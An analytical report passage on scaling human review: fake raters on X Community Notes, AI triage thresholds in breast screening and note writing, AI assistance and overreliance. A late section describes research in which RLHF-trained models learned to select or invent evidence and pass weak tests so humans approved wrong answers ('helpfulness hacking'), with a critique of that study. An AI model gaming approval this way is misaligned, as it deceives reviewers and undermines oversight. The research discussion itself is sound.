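The simplest defence against manipulation is to collect more votes on each item. In the earlier example of majority voting, three reviewers who were each right 80% of the time reached the right verdict on 89.6% of items. If one in ten judgements comes from someone who always votes the wrong way, the chance that a judgement is right falls to 72%, and three votes produce the right verdict only 81% of the time. Restoring the original accuracy takes seven votes per item, which reduces the output of a team of 1,000 reviewers from 120,000 verdicts a day to about 51,000. Extra votes help less if the dishonest reviewers concentrate on the same items.

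Platforms also try to keep false raters out. Meta (2025) requires an account at least six months old and either a verified phone number or two-factor login, then admits people from a waitlist at random. This makes it harder for a group to join together, but honest applicants also can't rate while they wait. X requires newcomers to build a rating record before they write notes. This protects the notes more than the ratings, because newcomers can rate from the start.

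X's filter on unreliable raters works on the ratings themselves. According to X's *Contributor scores*, an older version of its rules, a rating generally counts towards someone's record only if it comes before the note's first verdict, so people can't build a good record by agreeing with known outcomes. A filter that discards 10% of judgements reduces throughput by 10%, from 120,000 to 108,000 in the example.

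Filtering out raters does little good if it removes the wrong people. In the simulation by Truong and colleagues, most of the raters removed during a coordinated attack were honest. Judging raters by how often they match the consensus may also push people with minority views to vote with the majority, according to research cited by Andreou and Sirivianos. The researchers propose weighting raters by demonstrated reliability instead, which requires an independent way to know who was right.

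In May 2025, X extended another filter, which looks for suspiciously similar ratings (BetaNews, *X uses 'robustness update' to improve its flawed Community Notes system*, 2025). In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, X said the algorithm prevents such ratings from helping a note reach helpful status. The statement doesn't cover ratings that push a note down, which were the problem in the UK case.

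Requiring support from both camps has a similar weakness. A group will struggle to publish a false note because it has to win over people who usually disagree with it, but it can block an accurate note with enough opposition from one camp. The requirement also uses up ratings on notes that never get a verdict. If the 60 Los Angeles notes each received 80 ratings, the average in the data on disappearing notes, people submitted 4,800 ratings without getting a single correction published.

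Nudo and colleagues suggest limiting how much very active raters can contribute, or giving their ratings less weight. But if X ignored half of the ratings from the most active 20% of raters, it would lose about 40% of all ratings.

### Whether AI makes false raters cheaper

AI can't make a new account reach six months of age any sooner, but it can reduce the work of running many accounts. Meta's Oversight Board warns that AI agents could make it easier to create and manage accounts at scale, and notes that Meta still needs to collect data on the risk.

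The available evidence concerns accounts that post rather than rate. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* analysed pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026 and found that their operators used AI to translate posts, add images and behave more like ordinary users, rather than to flood the platform. Such accounts may be harder to detect. Alliance4Europe (2026) reports that even after a false network was identified before a Dutch election, X suspended only some of its members, and most were still active at a later check.

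Cheaper accounts would help most in an attack on the whole programme, which might need tens of thousands of them. They would help less in a campaign like the one in the UK, because a few people can run five accounts by hand.

### How worthless items use up capacity

Worthless items and false reports do harm even if reviewers judge every one correctly. When total work exceeds capacity and reviewers take items in order of arrival:

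verdicts on real items = V × R / (R + k × F)

V is the number of verdicts the team can reach per day, R the number of real items that arrive, and F the number of worthless ones. The term k is the work a worthless item takes relative to a real one.

Suppose a team can check 120,000 items a day, enough to cover the 115,000 real items that arrive. Then someone adds 10,000 worthless items, which make up 8% of the new total.

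| Work per worthless item, compared with a real one | Verdicts on real items per day | Coverage of real items |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 115,000 | 100% |
| The same | 110,400 | 96% |
| Three times as much | about 95,200 | 83% |

The damage depends heavily on how quickly reviewers can recognise a worthless item. Crude spam may take almost no time to reject, while a detailed false report can take longer to disprove than a true one to confirm.

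A smaller flood can still cause delays. With 4,000 worthless items that each take the normal amount of work to check, the team could still check everything, but its utilisation would rise from 95.8% to 99.2%. The average wait would be about five times as long, by the queueing rule given earlier.

Well-meant submissions also take up reviewers' time. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* shows how quickly a few writers can add to the reviewers' work. X's Keith Coleman told Indicator that people value these notes, but people still have to judge them all. Full Fact (2025) warns that this could clog the rating system, though the size of the effect is unknown. It also reports that X lists pressure on ratings from low-quality contributions among the programme's challenges.

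Full Fact suggests using AI to merge unpublished notes on the same topic into one. In the Los Angeles case, raters would then have had one text to judge instead of 51 accurate notes, although those who rejected the correction itself might still have voted it down.

Platforms can limit how much each account submits, or have one reviewer take a quick first look at everything. In the example with 10,000 worthless items, a ten-second look at all 125,000 arrivals would take about 350 hours, or 6% of the team's time. If it caught every worthless item, the team could reach verdicts on about 113,000 real items, up from 110,400. If it also wrongly dismissed 2% of the real items, 2,300 of them would never get a full review. If the worthless items looked real enough to pass, the team would spend the 350 hours and still have to review them all.

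## How AI triage stretches a fixed number of reviews

Software can screen every item without using the 350 hours of staff time in the last example. AI triage means using a model to choose which items people review, and in what order. The model scores each item, for instance by how likely it is to break a rule, and ranks them from highest to lowest. People work down the list until their time runs out, and the remaining items get an automatic verdict or none at all. People review no more items than before, but more of the items they review are bad.

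### How thresholds trade recall against workload

The threshold is the lowest score at which an item goes to a person. Lowering it catches more bad items but also gives people more harmless ones to read. Breast screening offers clear figures because doctors eventually learn of many cancers that screening missed. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports the scores, from 1 to 10, that an AI system gave to 13,896 mammography examinations, including 1,254 cancer cases. The table shows what people would see if they read only the examinations at or above a given threshold.

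| Scores that people read | Share of cancer-free examinations they read | Share of cancer cases they read |
|---|---|---|
| 10 only | 9.1% | 79.9% |
| 9 and 10 | 18.3% | 86.5% |
| 8 to 10 | 26.7% | 89.2% |
| 5 to 10 | 49.9% | 94.4% |
| 2 to 10 | 76.1% | 97.9% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

Cancers are much rarer in ordinary screening than in this sample, so the middle column is close to the share of all examinations that people would read in ordinary screening. A random tenth of examinations would contain about a tenth of the cancers, while the highest-scoring tenth contains about 80% of them. Reading further down the list finds fewer cancers per examination. In this sample, reading the 1,238 examinations with a score of 9 adds 83 cancers, or one for every 15 examinations. Reading the 3,049 with a score of 1 adds only 26, or one for every 117.

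Triage therefore softens the effect of rising volume. Suppose a moderation team has a filter this good and enough time to review the posts that score 9 or 10. If the number of posts doubles, the team has time only for those that score 10, and the share of bad posts it reviews falls from 86.5% to 79.9%. With random selection, the share would halve. But if the number of bad posts also doubles, from 1,000 to 2,000, the number that nobody reviews roughly triples, from 135 to 402.

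A filter's measured recall also depends on which bad items the researchers know about. In the Norwegian data, 92.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening scored 10, compared with only 40.0% of interval cancers, which came to light between screening rounds. Some interval cancers are probably not yet visible at screening, but radiologists overlook others. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that a newer version of one system gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, while the share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%. A platform that tests its filter only against moderators' past decisions could likewise see an improvement even if the filter gets no better at finding what moderators miss.

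### The limit on what screening can add

You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, derives a mathematical limit on how much a cheap filter can improve expensive checks. A model screens K items, and people verify at most B of them. A share p of the items is worth verifying, such as posts that break a rule. J measures, in bits, how much a score reveals about whether an item is one of these. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, and a useless score has a J of zero. The hit rate, the share of verified items that were worth verifying, then has this limit:

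hit rate ≤ p + 0.59 × √(J × K/B)

Choosing items at random gives a hit rate of p, and the rest of the formula is the most that screening can add. The product J × K/B is the information that screening supplies for each human check. The maximum gain grows with the square root of this product, so doubling it takes four times as much screening or scores that are four times as informative.

Suppose a platform has a million posts, 1,000 of them bad, and people can check 1,000. Then p is 0.001 and K/B is 1,000. Checking 1,000 posts at random would find one bad post on average. If J is 0.0001 bits, less than 1% of what a perfect score would reveal, the limit with screening is 0.001 + 0.59 × √0.1, or about 0.19. People could then find up to 190 bad posts, but would still miss more than 800.

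In practice, the gain would be much smaller. The formula is generous when bad items are rare, and the same information argument gives a tighter limit on the hit rate q:

q × log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ J × K/B

With the numbers above, q can't exceed about 0.03, which means 30 bad posts instead of 190.

The result also depends on how the scores are spread. If they follow a bell curve, few items stand far above the rest, and the 1,000 highest-scoring posts would include only two or three bad ones. By You's approximation, screening a million posts per check instead of 1,000 would then raise the gain by just under half. Screening adds much more when extreme scores are common. If scores twice as high were only 16 times rarer, the same increase in screening would multiply the gain by more than five. You therefore suggests doubling the number of screened items as a test. If the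 best few don't noticeably improve, more screening probably isn't worthwhile.

The model also assumes that nobody is trying to fool the filter. Spammers who learn what it flags can make their posts look ordinary, which lowers J. If they cut J to a hundredth of its original value, the maximum gain from screening would fall to a tenth. The model also leaves out reviewers' mistakes and differences in how long checks take.

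### How X's Community Writer saves ratings

On Community Notes, the human checks are ratings, and they are scarce. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system called the Community Writer, which is meant to use those ratings only on notes likely to succeed. All six authors work on Community Notes for the platform. The system's code is public.

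The Community Writer takes posts from four feeds. Posts enter these feeds when users request a note or show doubt in other ways, for example by asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether a post is true. The smallest feed, with the strongest signals, receives 428 posts a day, and the largest receives 24,389.

A filter then uses each post's content, its author's history and the engagement so far to estimate its chance of getting a helpful note. It drops many posts that too few people will see, because a note needs about ten ratings to count as helpful. Two versions of Grok research the remaining posts and either draft a note or decline to write one. Other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to be helpful, repeat the mistakes of recent failed notes, or cite sources that don't match the images in the post.

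Triage continues after the system submits a note. Another model checks the incoming ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. The system may also retry posts it handled very early, after users have had 45 more minutes to react.

Over 28 days in June 2026, the largest feed contained 682,889 posts. The filter passed 116,649 of them, and the models drafted notes on 76,787. The system submitted notes on 8,981 posts, and 946 of those posts got a helpful note from it. For each post that got a helpful note, the system screened about 720 posts, and raters had to consider its notes on only nine or ten.

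The filter also discards posts that deserve a note. Miller and colleagues measured this using posts on which people had written a helpful note. The table shows what share of those posts each feed contained, before and after filtering. The smallest feed, which has no filter, contained 24.3% of them.

| Feed | Posts in 28 days | Share that passed the filter | Posts with human-written helpful notes, before filtering | After filtering |
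|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 64,627 | 86.4% | 52.5% | 51.4% |
| XL | 181,702 | 54.4% | 70.3% | 64.9% |
| XXL | 682,889 | 17.1% | 73.4% | 55.8% |

In the largest feed, the filter removed 83% of all posts but only 24% of those with a human-written helpful note. Some of the discarded posts may be considered again later, because posts move into smaller feeds as more users question them. But the median post is about three hours old when it appears in the largest feed and nearly nine hours old when it appears in the next one. By then, many posts have already had more than half of their early reposts.

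This measure leaves out misleading posts that never got a helpful note. The filter learns from past notes which posts are likely to get a helpful one. Raters seldom approve notes on partisan or hard-to-check claims, so the filter will probably give those claims low scores. Skipping them saves ratings but may widen the gaps that Community Notes already has.

The Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of helpful notes while using 22% of ratings. Notes by other writers used nearly four times as many ratings per helpful note. Early withdrawal probably explains part of the difference. A failed note that the system withdraws after five ratings uses far fewer than the 81 that the average human-written note drew in R Street Institute's data.

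Early deletion could also remove good notes whose first raters are hostile, and a small group might exploit this by voting quickly. The deletion model has some protection against this because its input shows whether the ratings come from one side of the viewpoint line or both.

It is harder to tell how many extra posts get a note because of AI. The number of helpful notes per day, from people and AI together, rose by 86.0% between September 2025 and September 2026. Of the posts with a helpful note in June, 42% had no note from a person. Miller and colleagues conclude that AI extends the programme's coverage. But on posts where the Community Writer and someone else both proposed notes, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time, excluding deleted notes. People may have skipped other posts because an AI note was already there. R Street Institute's monthly figures provide some evidence against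 AI displacing human writers on a large scale. Human writers' output held fairly steady from September 2025 to March 2026, although AI was still writing less than 13% of notes by the end of that period.

### How the choice of posts affects comparisons

R Street Institute also finds that AI notes needed far fewer ratings, 304 for each helpful note compared with 908 for human notes. The calculation is:

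ratings per helpful note = average ratings per note / share of notes that become helpful

AI notes were about twice as likely as human notes to reach helpful status (18.0% versus 8.9%), and they received about a third fewer ratings per note (an average of 54.8 versus 81.3).

This doesn't show that AI notes are better written, because AI and people wrote about different posts. Suppose two equally good writers each succeed on 20% of easy posts and 5% of hard ones. One chooses easy posts 80% of the time and gets a success rate of 17%. The other chooses them 20% of the time and gets 8%.

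AI writers had to choose from posts that users had already questioned, while people could write about any post. About 18% of human notes defended the post, which AI writers' notes couldn't do, and X would never have published those notes. Leaving them out raises the human success rate from 8.9% to about 10.9%.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. On average, raters of all political leanings preferred the AI notes. Among politically neutral raters, 89.6% of ratings on the average AI note were "helpful", compared with 76.8% on the average human note. The gap was smaller among right-leaning raters, whose figures were 73.1% and 67.5%.

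Even so, only 13.1% of the AI notes were rated helpful, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. One reason is that the AI writer had to wait until enough users had questioned a post. On posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. AI notes averaged 59.5 ratings and human notes 109.9, and the bridging algorithm makes it harder for notes with few ratings to pass. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, the success rates were almost equal, at 27.9% for AI notes and 27.0% for human ones.

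These averages imply about 455 ratings per helpful AI note and 610 per helpful human note. That is an advantage of about 1.3 to one, far less than R Street Institute's three to one. The posts still weren't perfectly matched, because only 814 of the 1,597 had both kinds of note. When Li and Bakker looked at people who had rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties. In 54.4% of the rest, they rated the AI note higher, which suggests that AI notes are slightly better.

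Much of the threefold difference may therefore come from which posts the AI writers covered. Covering those posts can still be useful, since triage is meant to direct ratings to where they are most likely to produce a verdict. But the advantage would probably shrink if AI writers moved on to harder posts. Human writers would also look less efficient if AI took over the easy posts, even if the quality of their work stayed the same.

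The same problem affects estimates of how much more raters could achieve. R Street Institute counts 7,040 AI notes that had too few ratings for a verdict and projects that 6,193 of them would be judged helpful if fully reviewed. It assumes they would do as well as the AI notes that had verdicts, 88.8% of which were judged helpful. That rate leaves out about 15,500 AI notes that the algorithm had held back because their support was one-sided. When those are included, only 26% of the AI notes with enough ratings were judged helpful. At that rate, full review would add about 1,800 helpful notes.

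AI writers also add notes to some posts that don't need them, such as jokes. When raters marked an AI note "not helpful", about half the time they said the post hadn't needed a note, compared with 42% for human notes. Raters made this complaint in about 277,000 ratings, or 16% of all ratings on AI notes. At 90 seconds each, those ratings took about 6,900 hours.

### One operator writes most AI notes

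In May 2026, Indicator found that eight AI accounts had written half of all visible notes and described the people behind AI notes as hobbyists and researchers. But following X's disclosures this autumn, DiResta (2026) reports in *Briefing* that X itself operates the six Community Writer accounts, which wrote more than 90% of AI notes in September and 55% of all helpful notes.

Raters still decide whether a note appears, so X can't use these accounts to publish whatever it likes. But raters can only approve notes that someone has written, and one company's filter now has a large influence on which posts they consider. Any weakness in that filter affects most AI notes at once. Outsiders can inspect the code and prompts, but they can't fully predict from them how the trained models will score a particular post. The programme also depends heavily on these accounts, because more than half of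 helpful notes would disappear if X stopped running them and nobody replaced them.

Human writers provide some protection, since 30% of the posts with helpful notes in June had no AI note. Other AI writers could add more variety, but they face higher costs because, according to DiResta, outsiders have to pay for Grok and X's data, while X's engineers can use both for free. The Community Writer made about 240,000 drafts in June to get about 3,600 helpful notes, or roughly 66 drafts for each one. Miller and colleagues stress that it uses the same public interface as other AI writers and faces the same entry test and quotas, but these shared rules don't remove the difference in cost.

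About 9% of the notes from X's accounts are rated helpful, counting deleted notes. DiResta finds that this rate is similar to that of other leading AI writers and lower than that of some of the most prolific human writers, so it isn't clear that X's accounts owe their position to better notes.

While building an independent AI writer for the US midterms, DiResta also found that many state and local government websites block automated access. The software often had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat what an election official had already published. An independent AI writer may therefore be slow to challenge a false claim even if it has correctly identified the post as important.

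### A triage system tested against later cancers

In a more rigorous test of AI triage, Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the group without AI, two radiologists read each woman's images. In the other group, the AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

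The researchers then counted the cancers that appeared over the following two years or before the next screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group screened without AI. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the researchers mainly wanted to rule out an increase of more than 20%. The 95% confidence interval, from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, does rule that out. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared.

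Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues report that the AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. In the capacity formula, r fell from about 2.07 readings per woman to 1.16, so the same radiologists could screen about 79% more women. A similar rule would help the team of 1,000 reviewers who make three judgements on every item. If they made three judgements on the highest-scoring tenth and one on everything else, r would fall to 1.2 and their output would rise from 120,000 to 300,000 verdicts a day. That would be worthwhile only if single judgements were accurate enough for the low-scoring items.

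This evidence is stronger than the evidence from X because women were randomly chosen for AI triage, and many of the missed cancers were later found. Misleading posts that never get a note usually aren't discovered later, so a platform has to check a sample of what its filter discards to find the filter's mistakes.

A radiologist still read every woman's images, so the trial doesn't show that people can safely ignore low-scoring items. It also can't separate the effect of triage from the effect of the AI's marks on the images. Those marks may have helped radiologists find more cancers, but AI advice can also mislead reviewers who rely on it too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that the trial also didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or how often screening found cancers that would never have caused harm.

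A threshold that works in one place may also need adjusting elsewhere. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography system at 12 sites, where the researchers had to recalibrate the thresholds because the images differed from the earlier data. Online content probably changes faster than mammograms, and some of the people who produce it are trying to get past the filter.

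## What AI assistance does to reviewers' accuracy

AI assistance gives a reviewer a model's answer, evidence or draft to use while judging an item. For example, the Swedish screening system placed marks on mammograms. The main danger is overreliance, which means accepting a model's wrong advice when the reviewer alone would have been right. A common cause is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion without checking it.

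### When advice helps and when it harms

The effect on accuracy depends on how often the model is right:

change in accuracy = p × gain − (1 − p) × loss

Here p is the share of items the model gets right. The gain is how much reviewers' accuracy rises on those items, and the loss is how much it falls on the others.

Suppose a model is right on 80% of items, where its advice raises reviewers' accuracy from 85% to 90%, and wrong on the rest, where its advice lowers their accuracy from 70% to 40%. Overall accuracy then falls from 82% to 80%, a change of 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 30 = −2 percentage points. If the advice also cuts the time per judgement from 60 seconds to 45, the team of 1,000 reviewers in the earlier examples reaches 160,000 verdicts a day instead of 120,000, so a manager who only counts verdicts would see a large improvement despite the drop in accuracy.

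Majority voting makes the damage from wrong advice worse, because reviewers who see the same advice tend to make the same mistake. If their errors are otherwise independent, a majority of three is right on 90.8% of items without advice and 84.8% with it. Advice raises the number of wrong verdicts from about 11,000 to 24,000 a day and right verdicts from 109,000 to 136,000, so it might be worthwhile if mistakes are easy to correct.

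### Experiments with hard questions and court cases

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions about facts, long documents, specialist knowledge and deception. The model answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, while the majority vote of people was correct on 49.9%.

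The researchers then helped people with 122 questions on which the model was least confident by showing them its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues interpret this pattern as overreliance. But people's accuracy didn't fall where the model was wrong, so the advice did no measurable harm on balance. It mostly failed to help people catch the model's mistakes. Participants tended to stick with the first answer they saw, even when the second was correct.

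The team also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and asking people only about the parts the model was unsure of. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories but lowered it by 42 points on graduate-level science questions. It didn't help people detect deception. When the task was to judge whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, for instance, the model produced subtasks about gardening rather than about the AI's behavior.

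Assistance worked better in a study of default judgments, which are court rulings against people who haven't responded to a lawsuit. Staff at the Los Angeles Superior Court have about four minutes to check a debt-collection case against more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the ruling.

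They then trained 66 law students to review such cases and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. It gave a recommendation on whether each of seven requirements was met and quoted the relevant passages from the case files. Students with the assistant judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for those without it. They also spent 12.8 seconds (26%) less on each requirement.

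The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time. At that rate, its advice would reduce overall accuracy only if a wrong recommendation lowered accuracy by more than 12 times as much as a right one raised it. Some students accepted wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided students judged correctly, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

Much of the improvement came from assisted students rejecting fewer valid cases. Eleven of the reviewed cases had defects serious enough to prevent judgment. Unaided students rejected eight of them and assisted students nine, too small a difference to mean much. Assisted students did much better on 18 cases in which the creditor had asked for too much money, catching 17 while unaided students caught 11. Students had up to ten minutes per case, so they had more time to check the recommendations than court staff would.

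### Sending people the uncertain items

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI teams often performed worse than one of the partners working alone. People also found it harder to contribute when the AI was more accurate than they were.

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, looked for items on which people still had an advantage over AI. People and an AI fact-checker each judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The AI ran up to 50 times on each sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed. Overall, the AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Using people's verdicts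 for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

In a later round, people saw evidence that the AI had found. Their majority verdicts on the uncertain sentences were right 84.5% of the time, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of that increase probably came from practice, because many of the same people may have taken part in earlier rounds. In a further round with more experienced reviewers, overall accuracy was 90.3%, even though AI evidence no longer measurably helped them.

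This kind of routing also saves human time. People had to judge only the 15% of sentences that were uncertain, though these took longer. Reviewers with AI evidence made 14.8 judgements an hour, compared with 25.2 in the first round, which covered all the sentences. At those speeds, a team could cover about four times as many sentences in the same time as it could if people judged every one.

It can't correct mistakes the AI makes with confidence. The reported figures imply that the AI was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences that people didn't judge, which would be about three-quarters of the errors remaining in the best version.

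Xu and colleagues gained much less from routing, only 0.4 points over the AI alone, and their study was too small to show whether that gain was real. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of questions. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence predicted its errors no better than chance, so it couldn't be used to choose which items people should check. Routing therefore needs a model whose confidence is lower when it is likely to be wrong, and people who can do better than the model on those items.

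### Which kind of help works best

Jain and colleagues also compared different kinds of help on the 280 uncertain sentences by showing separate groups of reviewers different parts of the AI's work. The table shows individual reviewers' accuracy, or the direction of any statistically significant change from working unaided.

| What reviewers saw | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
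| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0%, not a significant change |
| AI verdict only | Higher | No significant change |
| AI verdict and confidence score | Higher | Lower |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Lower |
| The same, plus a confidence score | 84% | Lower |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

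Evidence without a verdict was the only kind of AI help that significantly raised reviewers' overall accuracy. The gain was about four points by the study's overall averages, or nearly six calculated from its table. Reasoning and verdicts gave reviewers a larger gain when the AI was right, but reviewers also relied on the AI too much when it was wrong.

Reviewers relied too much on the AI even though every confidence score on these sentences was 62% or lower and they saw written warnings that the AI could be misleading. People may understand from a low score that they should be careful but still be unable to find the mistake.

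AI help that benefits new reviewers can harm experienced ones. In the final round, unaided reviewers were right on 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the uncertain sentences, evidence no longer made a significant difference, but the full output with verdicts and confidence scores reduced the odds of a correct judgement by about 27%.

The court study suggests that showing a verdict can still be worthwhile if the model is usually right and reviewers can quickly check its sources. The AI's verdicts in the table were much less reliable, and only about 60% were correct. A platform could therefore show verdicts with sources on routine items and show only the evidence on uncertain ones.

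Another remedy is to make reviewers decide before they see the advice. Jain and colleagues cite 2021 research by Buçinca and colleagues in which this reduced overreliance. But it removes most of the time savings, because reviewers must first do the whole job unaided. If reading the advice then adds 15 seconds to a 60-second judgement, the example team's output falls from 120,000 verdicts a day to 96,000.

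Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, used this order with a chatbot. Participants first judged whether a news item was real or fake, then discussed it with the chatbot and judged it again. They changed their minds in 81% of conversations when their first judgement was wrong and in about 1% when it was right. The researchers had already removed the news items that the chatbot misjudged, so participants had little or no wrong advice to resist, which may explain why their use of advice looks ideal.

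Reviewers might also trust a model less if they see it fail. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid to use the tool on a new task that paid 50 cents if the tool succeeded. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

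Those bids moved in the right direction, but not far enough. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate and wanted to maximize their average earnings would have bid up to 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five. However, participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some may have doubted their ability to use it. Failures on easy diagrams didn't reduce bids significantly more than failures on hard ones. The experiment measured willingness to use a tool rather than accuracy in checking its work, so it is only indirect evidence about training reviewers.

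### When people correct an AI's draft

X's Collaborative Notes, introduced in February 2026, let people improve an AI's work before it reaches the public. When an experienced contributor flags a post, Grok drafts a note. Other contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes, which the system considers when it writes a new version.

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 note versions written up to 5 May 2026, covering 10,600 posts. About 40% of human suggestions disputed a claim, and 21% concerned whether the post needed a note. Nearly half gave neither a link nor a checkable claim. Grok adopted 38% of suggestions that criticised a source and 31% of editorial ones, but only 1% of those that expressed a moral or personal opinion.

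The last version of a note scored higher on average than the first, though scores often fell between versions. Revisions that included a challenge to the draft's main claim were associated with an extra 0.085 on the helpfulness score, which generally has to reach 0.40 for publication. Feedback from very active raters was associated with larger improvements, and feedback from people at the political extremes with smaller ones. These associations come from only 285 revisions and don't prove that the suggestions caused the improvement.

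Despite the revisions, only 1.8% of collaborative notes were rated helpful, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those by people alone. One likely reason is a lack of ratings. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, usually too few for publication, while the median human-only note had 23.

Each revision makes this shortage worse, because X treats the new version as a separate note. Only 41% of people who rated the first version came back to rate the second. De and colleagues suggest carrying earlier ratings forward, using people who rated both versions to estimate how much opinion has changed. This would reduce the number of new ratings needed, but a revision that introduced a mistake could keep the good ratings of an accurate first draft.

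The posts may also have been harder cases. About three-quarters of them had no other note from a person or an AI. If they would otherwise have had no note, even a low success rate adds some coverage, though getting it takes a lot of human attention.

### Training models to win approval

X has also used raters' past decisions on Community Notes to further train one of the Community Writer's two writing models to produce notes that people will find helpful. Miller and colleagues judge the system by how often raters approve its notes, which doesn't show whether the notes are accurate.

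Raters may approve more of a model's notes because more of them are accurate or because the inaccurate ones have become more convincing. Suppose 80% of the notes are accurate, and raters approve 70% of those and 30% of the inaccurate ones. The approval rate is 62%, and about one in ten approved notes is inaccurate. Now suppose training makes the inaccurate notes more convincing, so that raters approve 60% of them, and changes nothing else. The platform sees only that the approval rate has risen to 68%, but more than one in six approved notes is now inaccurate.

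Li, De and colleagues (2025), several of whom work on Community Notes at X, warn of this risk in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* and call it "helpfulness hacking". They nevertheless propose training models on community ratings. A separate model would predict how different kinds of raters would respond to a draft, and the writing model would earn a reward for drafts likely to win support across viewpoints. Such drafts can still contain mistakes that neither political camp notices.

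Approval has been a good guide to accuracy in at least one area. A 2024 study by Matthew Allen and colleagues, which Miller and colleagues cite, found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Those notes predate AI writers on X, so the result doesn't show whether approval remains as reliable once models are trained to obtain it.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for producing answers that people are likely to approve. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

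After the models were trained, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their work, although the work was hardly more accurate. With one method of calculating rewards, people accepted 65.1% of the models' wrong answers to questions about stories, up from 41.0% before training. The share of faulty programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The models had learned to select or invent evidence for their answers about the stories. In programming, the reward depended on passing two simple tests that were much like the ones people wrote themselves, so faulty programs could pass both sets of tests.

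In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with this setup. The system that gave out rewards never saw the stories. The model being trained saw only short extracts, which lacked the information needed to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. It couldn't learn to be right, so it had a strong incentive to sound convincing. Wen's team told Chandna and her colleagues that the limited information was meant to reflect realistic human evaluation.

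Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three training experiments with the full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the rewards increased, so the model no longer appeared to be gaming them. They didn't rerun the programming experiment or ask people to judge the new answers. Their result makes the original a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people, but such training could still mislead them.

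The risk is probably greatest when the people or systems that give approval don't see the evidence. A Community Notes rater who judges a note without opening its source is in much the same position as the reward system that never saw the stories. Community Notes ratings also come from ordinary users, and Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback from ordinary users has led deployed systems to mislead people.

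Li and colleagues suggest giving raters AI help to find such mistakes, for instance by having one model attack a note and another defend it. A similar format in the DeepMind experiment avoided overreliance but didn't make reviewers more accurate.

### Whether reviewers lose their skills

Assistance might also weaken people's ability to judge items unaided. Rani and colleagues followed 67 people over four weeks, with sessions at the start, after two weeks and at the end. In each session, participants judged news items unaided, discussed them with a chatbot, judged them again, and then judged new items without help.

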